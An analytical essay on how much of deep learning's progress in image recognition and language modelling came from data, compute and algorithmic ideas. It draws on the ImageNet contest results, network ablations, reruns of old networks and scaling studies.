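Entrants to the ImageNet challenge trained their programs on its roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs and classified a separate set of test photographs, whose labels the organisers withheld. A program could make five guesses per photograph, because many photographs show several objects but carry only one label. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5 percent.

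| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Five CNNs, averaged | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several CNNs, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Seven CNNs, averaged | 6.7% |
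| 2015 | ResNet | Much deeper CNNs | 3.57% |

The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* and cover only entries that trained on the contest's own images. The 2015 figure comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives a trained person's error as about 5 percent.

The contest's organisers changed 321 of the categories in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. But they kept the same training and test images from 2012 to 2014, while the error rate fell from 16.4 to 6.7 percent.

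The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in stages, most of them designed by hand. They first described many small patches of each picture with a formula such as SIFT, which records the directions in which the brightness changes. They then combined the descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. The Xerox team used Fisher vectors, which record how a picture's patches deviate from the typical patch, and compressed them to save memory. Only the last stage, a set of linear support vector machines, learned from the labels. Each machine handled one category and computed a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Extra labelled images could improve little besides that last stage, whereas a CNN adjusts every stage to the labels. This may be why a million images helped the older methods so little at first.

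In 2012 AlexNet's error was 16.4 percent, while the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using Fisher vectors and linear classifiers, had 26.2 percent. The organisers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images at random, and the 99.9 percent confidence intervals extended less than half a point either way. Xerox, which had won in 2011, entered again and got 27.1 percent, slightly worse than its winning score, although the dog breeds added that year may have made the task harder.

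AlexNet was the only deep network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), so its win could still reflect its team's skill. The 2013 results are more informative because most teams had switched to CNNs by then. Of the 18 teams that the organisers list for classification that year, 16 had a lower error rate than the 2012 runner-up's 26.2 percent. The median team's error rate fell from about 27 percent in 2012 to about 18 percent in 2013.

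Some groups competed both before and after switching to CNNs. The error rate of Andrew Zisserman's group at Oxford fell from 27.0 percent in 2012, with hand-designed features, to 15.2 percent in 2013 and 7.3 percent in 2014 with very deep CNNs. The University of Amsterdam's group went from 29.6 to 14.3 to 12.1 percent. The images were the same throughout, and one year of GPU improvements cannot have halved the error rate alone, so most of the change between 2012 and 2013 must have come from adopting CNNs and the methods for training them. Those methods included training a single network on GPUs for days, so the switch was partly a switch to using more compute.

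### Did extra images help?

AlexNet's often-cited 15.3 percent error came from seven networks, two of which had first trained on extra images from the larger ImageNet collection. The five networks trained only on the contest's images had an error of 16.4 percent, which is the fair figure to compare with the runner-up's 26.2 percent.

Krizhevsky and Sutskever also report the effect of more images on a single network. One CNN trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2 percent. Another, with an additional layer, was first trained on the larger collection, which had about twelve times as many images, and had an error of 16.6 percent. In 2013, outside images lowered Clarifai's error from 11.7 to 11.2 percent. In 2014 the organisers opened a separate track for entries with outside data, and its best result was 11.4 percent, compared with 6.7 percent in the main track.

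These gains are small next to the ten-point gap between AlexNet and its rivals, but they don't show that data mattered little. The extra pictures mostly belonged to other categories, so they were less useful than a twelvefold increase in pictures of the contest's own thousand categories would have been. All the entrants also had 1.2 million images to train on, so the contest cannot show how they would have ranked with 10,000.

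### How AlexNet worked, and which parts mattered

The first of AlexNet's eight layers applies 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving four pixels at a time. The second applies 256 filters of 5 by 5, and the next three apply 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 by 3. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow, and then a final layer with one output per category. The network has 650,000 units.

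AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580, a gaming graphics card that sold for about $500 at launch. Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. A network trained on one card, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher.

That comparison is the closest the paper comes to testing the effect of compute. On the 2010 contest data, where the group ran most of its experiments, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0 percent, against 25.7 for the best published result with Fisher vectors. If the half-width network's error was 1.2 points higher there, it would still have led by more than seven points, so a single $500 card would have been enough to win. A machine a thousand times slower would not have been, but the experiment doesn't show how much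 slower a machine could have been before the advantage disappeared.

The group removed or changed other parts too:

| Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove one of the middle convolutional layers | Top-1 error about 2 points higher |
| Halve the filters in most convolutional layers | Top-1 error 1.7 points higher, top-5 error 1.2 |
| Leave out response normalisation | Top-1 error 1.4 points higher, top-5 error 1.2 |
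| Leave out random shifts of colour in training | Top-1 error over 1 point higher |
| Use ordinary instead of overlapping pooling | Top-1 error 0.4 points higher, top-5 error 0.3 |
| Classify one patch of each test image instead of averaging ten | Top-1 error 1.5 points higher, top-5 error 1.3 |
| Replace ReLU with the older tanh function | Six times as many training steps, on a small test network |
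| Leave out random patches and mirroring | "Substantial overfitting", no error figure |
| Leave out dropout | "Substantial overfitting", no error figure |

Response normalisation scales down a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same position. Pooling downsamples the output, and its windows overlap when they are wider than the step from one window to the next.

No part with its own top-5 figure accounts for much more than one point of the 8.7-point lead. The parts that the group thought most important have no such figure. Krizhevsky and Sutskever ranked ReLU as the most important new feature. Their evidence is a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, which reached 25 percent training error six times faster with ReLU than with tanh. They concluded that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Random patches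 and mirroring nominally multiplied the training set by 2,048, and without them the group would have had to use much smaller networks.

So these ideas acted largely as substitutes for more compute and data. ReLU sped up training about as much as a processor several times faster would have. Random patches partly made up for having fewer photographs, and so did dropout, although it roughly doubled the number of training steps and so required more compute. AlexNet's size can't be credited separately from these ideas, because their main use was to make a network that large trainable in a week. The ablations can't divide the credit either, because nobody reported the error of a full-size AlexNet without ReLU or dropout.

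The depth result is a little easier to interpret. Each convolutional layer holds at most 1 percent of the weights, yet removing a middle one raised top-1 error by about 2 points, more than any other change with a reported figure. But those layers account for a large share of the arithmetic, so removing one also reduces compute.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" states that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how much training time was tolerable, and that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Bigger datasets turned out to be unnecessary for the next two years, as the error more than halved by 2014 on the same 1.2 million images.

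### Two routes to the same score in 2014

The networks that took first and second place in 2014 improved on AlexNet in nearly opposite ways. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, note that their Oxford entry, VGG, kept the classical architecture of LeCun's 1989 network and only made it much deeper.

Their main technique was to use 3-by-3-pixel filters throughout. Three such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 7-by-7 filters. If each layer has C input and C output feature maps, the three layers need 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² weights, compared with 49C² for the single layer, and they include two more non-linear steps.

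In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed Google's network, GoogLeNet, to make the best use of a fixed limit of 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. The network consists mostly of Inception modules, which run filters of several sizes side by side. To reduce computation, filters of 1 by 1 pixel first merge the incoming feature maps into fewer maps.

The first module receives 192 feature maps of 28 by 28 values. Applying 32 filters of 5 by 5 directly would take 28 × 28 × 192 × 25 × 32 ≈ 120 million multiply-adds. Merging the 192 maps into 16 first, and then applying the same 32 filters, takes about 12 million in total.

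| | AlexNet | VGG (19 layers) | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| Weights | 60 million | 144 million | 6.8 million |
| Multiply-adds per forward pass | 0.72 billion | 19.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top-5 error, best single network | 18.2% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Top-5 error, contest entry | 16.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

VGG's operation count and GoogLeNet's number of weights come from adding up the layers listed in each paper. Szegedy and colleagues claim that GoogLeNet has twelve times fewer weights than AlexNet, but the layers they list give about nine times fewer. VGG's single network beats VGG's contest entry because Simonyan and Zisserman trained better versions after the deadline.

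VGG and GoogLeNet were less than a percentage point apart, yet VGG did 13 times the arithmetic per image and had 21 times the weights. Training a VGG network took two to three weeks on four Nvidia Titan Black cards. The standard formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training the 19-layer version over 74 epochs, some 24 times AlexNet's total. VGG relied mainly on applying more compute to an old design, while GoogLeNet relied mainly on a better design, so at this level of accuracy compute and design could partly substitute for each other.

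GoogLeNet also allows a fairly controlled comparison with AlexNet. When each is a single network that averages its predictions over ten patches per picture, AlexNet's error on the contest's validation images is 18.2 percent and GoogLeNet's is 9.15 percent. GoogLeNet uses only about twice as much arithmetic per pass. Google trained it on ordinary processors, and the team estimated that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week. Even if training took several times AlexNet's compute, halving the error with that much compute is a large gain from ideas. Hernandez and Brown later used the same kind of comparison to estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold.

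Szegedy and colleagues went further and claimed that recent progress was "mainly a consequence of new ideas, algorithms and improved network architectures". Their own results partly undercut this. A single GoogLeNet run once on each test picture had an error of 10.07 percent. The entry that won the 2014 contest averaged seven networks over 144 patches of each picture, which multiplied the arithmetic at test time by 1,008 and cut the error by a third, to 6.67 percent. AlexNet's 2012 entry, with an error of 16.4 percent, had used five networks and ten patches, or 50 passes per picture. The 2014 entry used about 40 times as much arithmetic on each test picture as AlexNet's.

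"Going Deeper with Convolutions" was more cautious about why its design worked. The design came from a theory about sparse connections between units, and the paper called it "still questionable" whether that theory explained the network's quality.

### Compute was free to vary

The contest fixed the data but not the compute, so winners usually differed from losers in both method and compute. VGG's depth experiments show how hard it is to separate the two. With training images at one fixed size, networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers had top-5 errors of 10.4, 9.9, 8.8 and 9.0 percent. The arithmetic per pass rose from 7.6 to 11.3, 15.5 and 19.6 billion multiply-adds, while the number of weights hardly changed. Depth is an architectural choice, but going from 11 to 16 layers, which reduced the error, also roughly doubled the compute.

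Simonyan and Zisserman ran one test that nearly holds compute constant. They replaced each pair of 3-by-3 layers in the 13-layer network with a single 5-by-5 layer that covers the same area. Based on the layer sizes, the shallower network needs about 9.4 billion multiply-adds and the deeper one about 11.3 billion. The shallower network's top-1 error was 7 percent higher, or about two percentage points if the figure is relative and seven if it is absolute. Either way, the extra depth seems to have helped more than the small amount of extra arithmetic.

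They also tested AlexNet's response normalisation and found that it did not help their 11-layer network, which had an error of 10.4 percent without it and 10.5 percent with it. It had reduced AlexNet's error by 1.2 points. An ablation result from one network doesn't always carry over to another.

It seems unlikely that AlexNet's rivals in 2012 lacked the compute. AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards cost about $1,000, and the Amsterdam group had already trained a support vector machine on a GPU for its 2011 entry in the contest's object-localisation task. The rivals lacked a method that could use several days of GPU time to improve accuracy. Someone might have found a way to use a hundred times more compute on Fisher vectors, but no contest entry did so.

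The organisers tried to separate the effect of data from that of methods in another of their tasks, object detection, where a program has to find and outline every object from 200 categories. They score it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the training set also grew. Amsterdam's winning 2013 program scored 26.3 when retrained on the larger 2014 set, so the extra data added 3.7 points. The same group's new program scored 32.0 on that set, so a year's work on the method added another 5.7 points. Across several such comparisons, extra training images added 1 to 4 points.

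From this the organisers concluded that the 21-point rise came from "impressive algorithmic innovation" and not just from more data. The comparison of the two Amsterdam programs supports their claim that more data wasn't the only cause. But it doesn't separate compute from algorithms, so any gain that didn't come from data was counted as algorithmic. Google's winning detector averaged six networks, which raised its score from about 40 to 43.9. Running six networks instead of one takes more compute, and it raised the score about as much as the extra training images did.

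### Contests with little data

GPU-trained CNNs from Schmidhuber's Swiss laboratory won four contests, each with far fewer images than ImageNet has. These wins are evidence against the view that large datasets were essential to the rise of CNNs. The contests covered Chinese characters, traffic signs, image segmentation, and the detection of dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue.

The traffic-sign contest is the most instructive, because Schmidhuber gives the errors of several entrants. His group's CNN misread 0.56 percent of the signs, while people misread 1.16 percent on average. A CNN from LeCun's team came second among the machines, at 1.69 percent. The best method without a neural network made about six times as many errors as the winner, or roughly 3.4 percent. Both CNNs beat the methods without neural networks on a modest dataset, but the threefold gap between the two CNNs came from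 something other than convolution or data.

The group's fast GPU code may explain the gap, but the winning system also combined several networks, and Schmidhuber reports no compute figures for LeCun's team. These wins do weaken the claim that neural networks were waiting for more data, at least for narrow tasks. Krizhevsky and Sutskever wrote that datasets of tens of thousands of images were enough for simple recognition tasks.

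The small-data evidence that algorithms mattered is, if anything, stronger for recurrent networks. LSTMs won three handwriting competitions in 2009, and the GPU code behind the Swiss CNNs can't explain those wins because it dates from 2011. The new element was CTC, and the wins don't seem to have relied on a very large dataset or a jump in hardware.

The TIMIT speech collection contains only a few hours of people reading sentences aloud, and programs are scored by the percentage of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) they get wrong. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton reached an error of 17.7 percent with several stacked LSTM layers, the lowest recorded on TIMIT until then. Among their networks with about 3.8 million weights, a single wide LSTM layer had an error of 23.0 percent and three narrower layers had 18.6. A recurrent network uses each weight once per step, so the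 two did about the same arithmetic for each second of speech, though the deeper one trained for more epochs. A network with about as many weights but plain tanh units in place of the LSTM's gates had an error of 37.6 percent. The gates, which were 13 to 16 years old by then, halved the error with the data and the size of the network held nearly constant.

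## Old networks trained again with newer means

The winner and runner-up in a contest usually differ in method, compute and skill. Researchers can separate these factors somewhat better by retraining an old network. Adding only faster hardware or more data shows how much improvement comes from resources, while replacing only the training method shows how much comes from new ideas. In practice hardly anyone has managed to change only one factor, because most newer training methods need more passes through the data, and therefore more compute, to improve results.

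Reruns also benefit from hindsight, because someone who retrains a 1989 network in 2022 already knows which techniques work. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find out by trial and error on much slower machines. A rerun therefore gives roughly an upper limit on what the network's inventors could have achieved with it.

### Plain networks on a graphics card

The closest thing to a test of hardware alone came from the Swiss group that later won the traffic-sign contest. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of fully connected layers. Few people expected much of these networks at the time, because deep perceptrons had seemed no better than shallow ones and more complicated methods held the records on the MNIST digits. The group wondered whether deep perceptrons really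 failed or just needed more training time.

They trained five of them on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation, the old tanh function and no pre-training.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 million | 23.4 hours | 0.49% |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 million | 44.2 hours | 0.46% |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 million | 66.7 hours | 0.41% |
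| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 million | 114.5 hours | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 million | 107.7 hours | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The best earlier results, 39 and 40 errors, came from CNNs, and the one with 39 had needed layer-by-layer pre-training. The group called its improvement significant, but chance can shift a count of that size by about six. It is safer to conclude only that a plain network had caught up with the best specialised ones, which was itself surprising.

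The result depended on the graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 280 that ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Training the best network took five days on the card and would have taken more than six months on the processor. The group also estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried perceptrons on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. The same run would have taken about ten years at that speed, and the smallest of the five networks would have taken two.

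Cireşan and colleagues report that training each network took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per pass, so by the standard formula, this is at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 90,000 times the total for the 1989 digit network and a little over 1 percent of AlexNet's.

In the abstract, the group attributes its result to many layers, many units per layer, many deformed training images and graphics cards. It suggests in the conclusion that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although it expects methods that combine the two to prevail.

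The deformed images weaken that conclusion. At the start of every epoch, the program rotated, stretched or slanted each digit, then warped it to imitate the small tremors of a writing hand, so the network hardly ever trained on the same image twice. Deforming the images is an algorithmic idea, and the elastic warping came from a 2003 MNIST study by other researchers. The group reported no run without the deformations. Without them, a network with 12 million weights and only 60,000 distinct images would probably have overfitted badly, so the graphics card alone might have achieved little.

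The perceptron in that 2003 study, which had one hidden layer of 800 units and an error of 0.70 percent, is a fairer baseline for judging the effect of hardware. Halving that error to 0.35 percent took a bigger, deeper network and days of GPU time, so compute may account for most of the improvement.

MNIST, with its small grey digits, is also an easy task, on which enough compute can make up for the lack of convolution. In 2011 the same laboratory's GPU-trained CNNs matched the perceptrons' 0.35 percent error, but they fell below 1 percent after three epochs, while the perceptrons had needed 20 to 30. The group did not claim that perceptrons with enough compute could match CNNs on ImageNet photographs.

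### The 1989 digit network with modern training

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network to see how much he could improve it with 33 years of later ideas. In the course exercise *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, based on his blog post, students repeat his steps on Chameleon, an academic computing testbed.

Training had taken three days on the original workstation but took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. His copy misread 4.09 percent of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.0 percent in 1989. He then made four changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

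| Change | Epochs | Test error | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Modern loss | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| Modern optimiser | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Shift training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |

(Some of his printed counts are one lower than the percentages imply.)

The 1989 network was trained to output +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the others. The modern loss, cross-entropy, instead penalises the network for giving the correct digit a low probability. With this loss, the network learned its training images perfectly but did no better on the test images, a clear case of overfitting. The new optimiser, AdamW, adapts the step size for each weight and helped a little. Most of the improvement came from the last two steps, which both counteract overfitting. ReLU, which the AlexNet paper ranked as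 the network's most important new feature, gave no substantial gain when Karpathy added it alone to the original network.

He also tested the effect of more data, by raising the number of training images from 7,291 to 50,000.

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 training method | 4.09% (82 misread) | 2.74% (54) |
| Modern training method | 1.59% (32) | 1.25% (24) |

Across these four results the error falls by 2.84 points, and the split of credit again depends on which change is counted first. If the modern method is counted first, it gets 88 percent of the fall and the extra data gets 12 percent. If the data is counted first, the method gets 52 percent and the data 48 percent. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives 70 percent to the method and 30 percent to the data. The two partly substitute for each other, since the extra images cut the error by a third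 under the old method but by only about a fifth under the new one.

Neither factor was isolated, however, because compute rose along with both. At 80 epochs, the modern method made about 3.5 times as many image presentations as the baseline. Karpathy rounded this up to almost four and estimated that the 1989 workstation would have needed nearly 12 days instead of three. The run with more data and the old method took 100 epochs of 50,000 images, or 5 million presentations. That is about 30 times the baseline and would have taken the workstation three months. The apparent effect of data therefore combines the effects of seven times the data and 30 times the compute.

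Karpathy found that more epochs alone did not substantially improve the original 1989 network. Extra compute helped little without new images or new methods. He didn't report results for the modern method trained for only 23 epochs, as in 1989, so nobody knows how much of its gain would remain with that little training.

The test digits are another limitation. Karpathy believed that the original dataset was lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and drew the right number of them at random. The originals have probably survived, at least in processed form. According to R Documentation's *zip.train*, a package for the R statistics software includes 7,291 training and 2,007 test digits of 256 grey values each, which the AT&T group made available. Both counts match the 1989 paper, and the web page *zip info* describes the same set as digits from US Postal Service envelopes. R Documentation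 also calls the test set notoriously difficult and an error of 2.5 percent excellent. Karpathy's 1.59 percent may therefore look too good beside the 5.0 percent of 1989. Comparisons among his own runs are safer because they all used the same kind of digits, but the difference between 24 and 32 errors is too small to be sure of. He also chose his changes while watching the test error, which makes the later results look slightly better than they are.

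Weight normalisation didn't substantially improve the small CNN, and a tiny vision Transformer with about as many weights and operations did worse. Karpathy thought that other newer ideas, such as residual connections, only become relevant in much larger networks. He expected that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further improvements.

The rerun counts against the simplest form of the claim that early networks were only waiting for more compute and data. The 1989 design was good, but it lacked training methods that would have removed about 60 percent of its errors with no new images. AT&T could have managed the extra training time, and a method such as shifting images by one pixel doesn't need advanced hardware. On a problem this small, a lack of ideas held the network back at least as much as a lack of resources.

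### Better recipes for ResNet

The same kind of experiment gives clearer results on a larger network. ResNet, the CNN that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, has shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. Its 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became the standard baseline for new designs. Many researchers trained their own designs with the latest methods but took the ResNet score from an older paper.

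Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the ResNet-50 architecture unchanged and looked for the best way to train it on the contest's 1.28 million images. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's best guess is right. The compute column below is calculated from the number of epochs and the image size, since the amount of arithmetic in a convolution grows with the number of pixels.

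| Training recipe | Epochs | Training image size | Compute (original = 1) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 75.3% |
| Short | 100 | 160 × 160 | 0.6 | 78.1% |
| Medium | 300 | 224 × 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Long | 600 | 224 × 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

Of these reruns, the short recipe gives the best evidence that ideas mattered. With the same network and photographs, it raised accuracy by 2.8 points using about 40 percent less arithmetic. About 0.3 points of this came from using a larger part of each test image. The recipe blends pairs of training photographs into one, applies random distortions, lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve, and uses a loss that treats every object in a blended image as present. The long recipe added another 2.3 points but took about 12 times the arithmetic and seven times as many hours as the short one.

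An experiment at Google shows why the extra epochs pay off only with the right methods. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, started from a 200-layer ResNet with a top-1 accuracy of 79.0 percent and added one improvement at a time:

| Addition | Accuracy after it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth learning-rate schedule | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
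| Averaging the weights over training | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (less than full certainty in the labels) | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Randomly skipping layers | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| Random image distortions | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Weaker weight decay | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| Adjusted downsampling (ResNet-D) | 83.4% | +0.5 |

Nearly four times the compute made the network worse, because it overfitted. The extra compute helped only after later steps had limited the overfitting, as in Karpathy's control.

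The last two additions change the architecture. Squeeze-and-excitation, for example, rescales each feature map according to the content of the whole image. Bello and colleagues attributed 3.2 of the 4.4 points of improvement to training methods. They found a similar split in video classification, where training methods accounted for 4.0 of 4.8 points.

The three-quarters share depends on the order in which the changes were added, though. The largest step was weakening weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so also limits overfitting. This added 1.5 points after the other methods were in place, but in separate tests on 50-layer and 200-layer networks without those methods, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 points. The gain therefore came from the combination. The training methods' share also includes the benefit of the longer run, so some of it is due to compute.

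Bello and colleagues studied scaling, the third factor, in separate experiments. They enlarged ResNets by adding layers, widening the layers or using larger images, and found that the best choice depended on the length of training. Widening worked best when training lasted 10 epochs, and adding layers worked best when it lasted 350. A design rule developed on a small compute budget could therefore be wrong on a large one.

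They also compared an enlarged ResNet with an EfficientNet, one of a 2019 family of CNNs designed to need little arithmetic. Both reached 84.0 percent accuracy. The ResNet used 1.8 times as many FLOP per image but trained 2.7 times faster on Google's own chips, because EfficientNet spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. A new algorithm can therefore reduce compute measured in FLOP while increasing training time.

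### How much of a newer design's lead survives

Wightman and colleagues also applied their long training recipe to other networks. The table lists only those that use about as many multiply-adds per image as ResNet-50, between 4.0 and 4.6 billion, so that differences in compute per image are small.

| Network | Earlier accuracy | Lead over ResNet-50 | Retrained accuracy | Lead over ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
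| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | | 80.4% | |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | +0.6 | 80.0% | −0.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | +1.5 | 80.5% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | +3.2 | 80.7% | +0.3 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 79.4% | +3.3 | 81.5% | +1.1 |
| ViT-S (a Transformer) | 79.8% | +3.7 | 80.6% | +0.2 |

Most of the newer networks' leads nearly vanish, because they had come largely from better training, which the newer networks got first. The table exaggerates this, because the group tuned the recipe for ResNet-50 and did not adjust it for the others. With a 300-epoch recipe tuned for the small Transformer, the Transformer reached 80.4 percent and ResNet-50 reached 79.2. With ResNet-50's own 300-epoch recipe, the Transformer reached 79.6 and ResNet-50 reached 79.9. Repeating ResNet-50's recipe with 100 random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so both gaps are larger than the usual noise. On a second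 set of test photographs, the Transformer was ahead with either recipe. Training every network with the same recipe is therefore not a neutral test, and Wightman and colleagues recommend optimising architecture and training together.

Some gains from newer architectures remain when older networks are retrained. EfficientNet-B2 also scored 80.4 percent with the long recipe, and it does about a quarter of ResNet-50's arithmetic per image. But it took 608 GPU-hours to train, compared with 440 for ResNet-50.

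These results shift credit for the rise mostly from architecture to training methods, both of which are algorithmic ideas. They therefore make it harder to measure progress in architecture from published scores, but are a smaller problem for dividing progress between ideas and compute.

### Tuned LSTMs against newer recurrent networks

By 2017, newer recurrent designs had been beating the LSTM on standard language modelling tests for several years. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the comparisons were unfair because teams had used different code and had put different amounts of effort into tuning settings. They compared the LSTM with the recurrent highway network, which takes several processing steps for each word, and the NAS cell, which came from an automated search that had tried thousands of designs on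 one of the datasets used in the comparison.

The measure was perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 60 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to pick among 60 equally likely ones, so lower is better. All three networks had the same number of weights, and a program searched for each network's best settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of dropout. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text, networks with about 24 million weights scored as follows:

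| Network | Published test perplexity | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The published LSTM figure comes from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014), which had already lowered it from 114.5 with dropout and a larger network. After retuning, the LSTM went from last place to first. Even a single-layer LSTM with 10 million weights reached 59.6, better than the 62.4 published for a NAS network with 54 million. The LSTM's lead was wider on Wikitext-2, a collection about twice as large, where it reached 65.9, against 69.8 for the NAS cell and 75.6 for the highway network.

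To measure the effect of chance, Melis and colleagues also retrained their best networks with different random seeds, and estimated that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is robust. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell on the Penn Treebank only just exceeds that. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had tuned it harder in the first place.

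Only the cell of the LSTM that beat its successors dated from 1997, so the result doesn't show that new ideas were unnecessary. The network used the same table of word representations for input and output, an idea from 2016, and perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2 without it. It also used a form of dropout for recurrent networks from the same year, and perplexity rose to 64.5 when that was removed. According to *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018), an LSTM without such techniques does as well as or better than older models that count short word sequences, but much worse than the best neural models. The same paper rates AWD-LSTM, another standard LSTM with newer methods against overfitting, above many more elaborate designs. AWD-LSTM came out in parallel with the DeepMind study and reached 57.3 on the Penn Treebank.

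These collections are also small, which makes methods against overfitting especially useful. Melis and colleagues ran a third test on Enwik8, where the networks trained on 90 million characters of text. There the LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character, and the NAS cell had 1.33. The best published highway network had done slightly better, at 1.27, probably because it used more compute. The retuned networks trained for 14 epochs, about a tenth as long. With more text, the advantage of careful tuning mostly disappeared, and the length of training mattered more.

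### Tuning costs compute too

Showing that the LSTM ranked first took a lot of computing. The tuning program needed about 1,500 training runs to find the best settings for a four-layer LSTM. Melis and colleagues estimated that a simple grid of five values for each of six settings, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs (the paper prints 6⁵, or nearly 8,000), would only have come within 3.0 of the tuner's best perplexity. That gap is larger than the LSTM's lead over the NAS cell.

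This makes tuned results hard to classify. A better learning rate counts as an algorithmic idea, but researchers find it by using compute that is left out when only the final training run is counted. For the four-layer LSTM, the final run used less than a thousandth of the total. Some of what the literature counts as algorithmic progress is therefore uncounted compute, and the share is probably larger for teams with more machines. Melis and colleagues suggested that researchers compete in "leagues" with fixed computing budgets, so that a win would no longer depend on who could run more trials.

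Fast hardware also changes what counts as a fair test of an idea. Running the same 1,500 trials on the 1989 digit network would have taken LeCun's group about 12 years on their workstation, while Karpathy's laptop could run them in a day and a half.

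## Experiments that change only the amount of data or compute

In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the method fixed, train increasingly large networks or use increasingly large portions of a dataset, and record how the error falls. Retraining an old network, by contrast, usually changes both the method and the amount of compute.

### The case for data before deep networks

Language researchers argued for more data years before deep networks became common. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were already online, while most groups still compared their algorithms on a million words or fewer. They chose confusion set disambiguation, in which a program picks the right word from a set that writers mix up, such as "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the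 correct choice, so nobody had to label it by hand, and they could train several learning methods on far more data than anyone had used for the task. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the training sets were portions of a billion-word collection and that the error appears to have followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in data cut the error by about the same fraction.

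Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made the general case for data in their 2009 essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". According to *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017), the three argued that AI, unlike physics, is more likely to advance through data-driven approaches.

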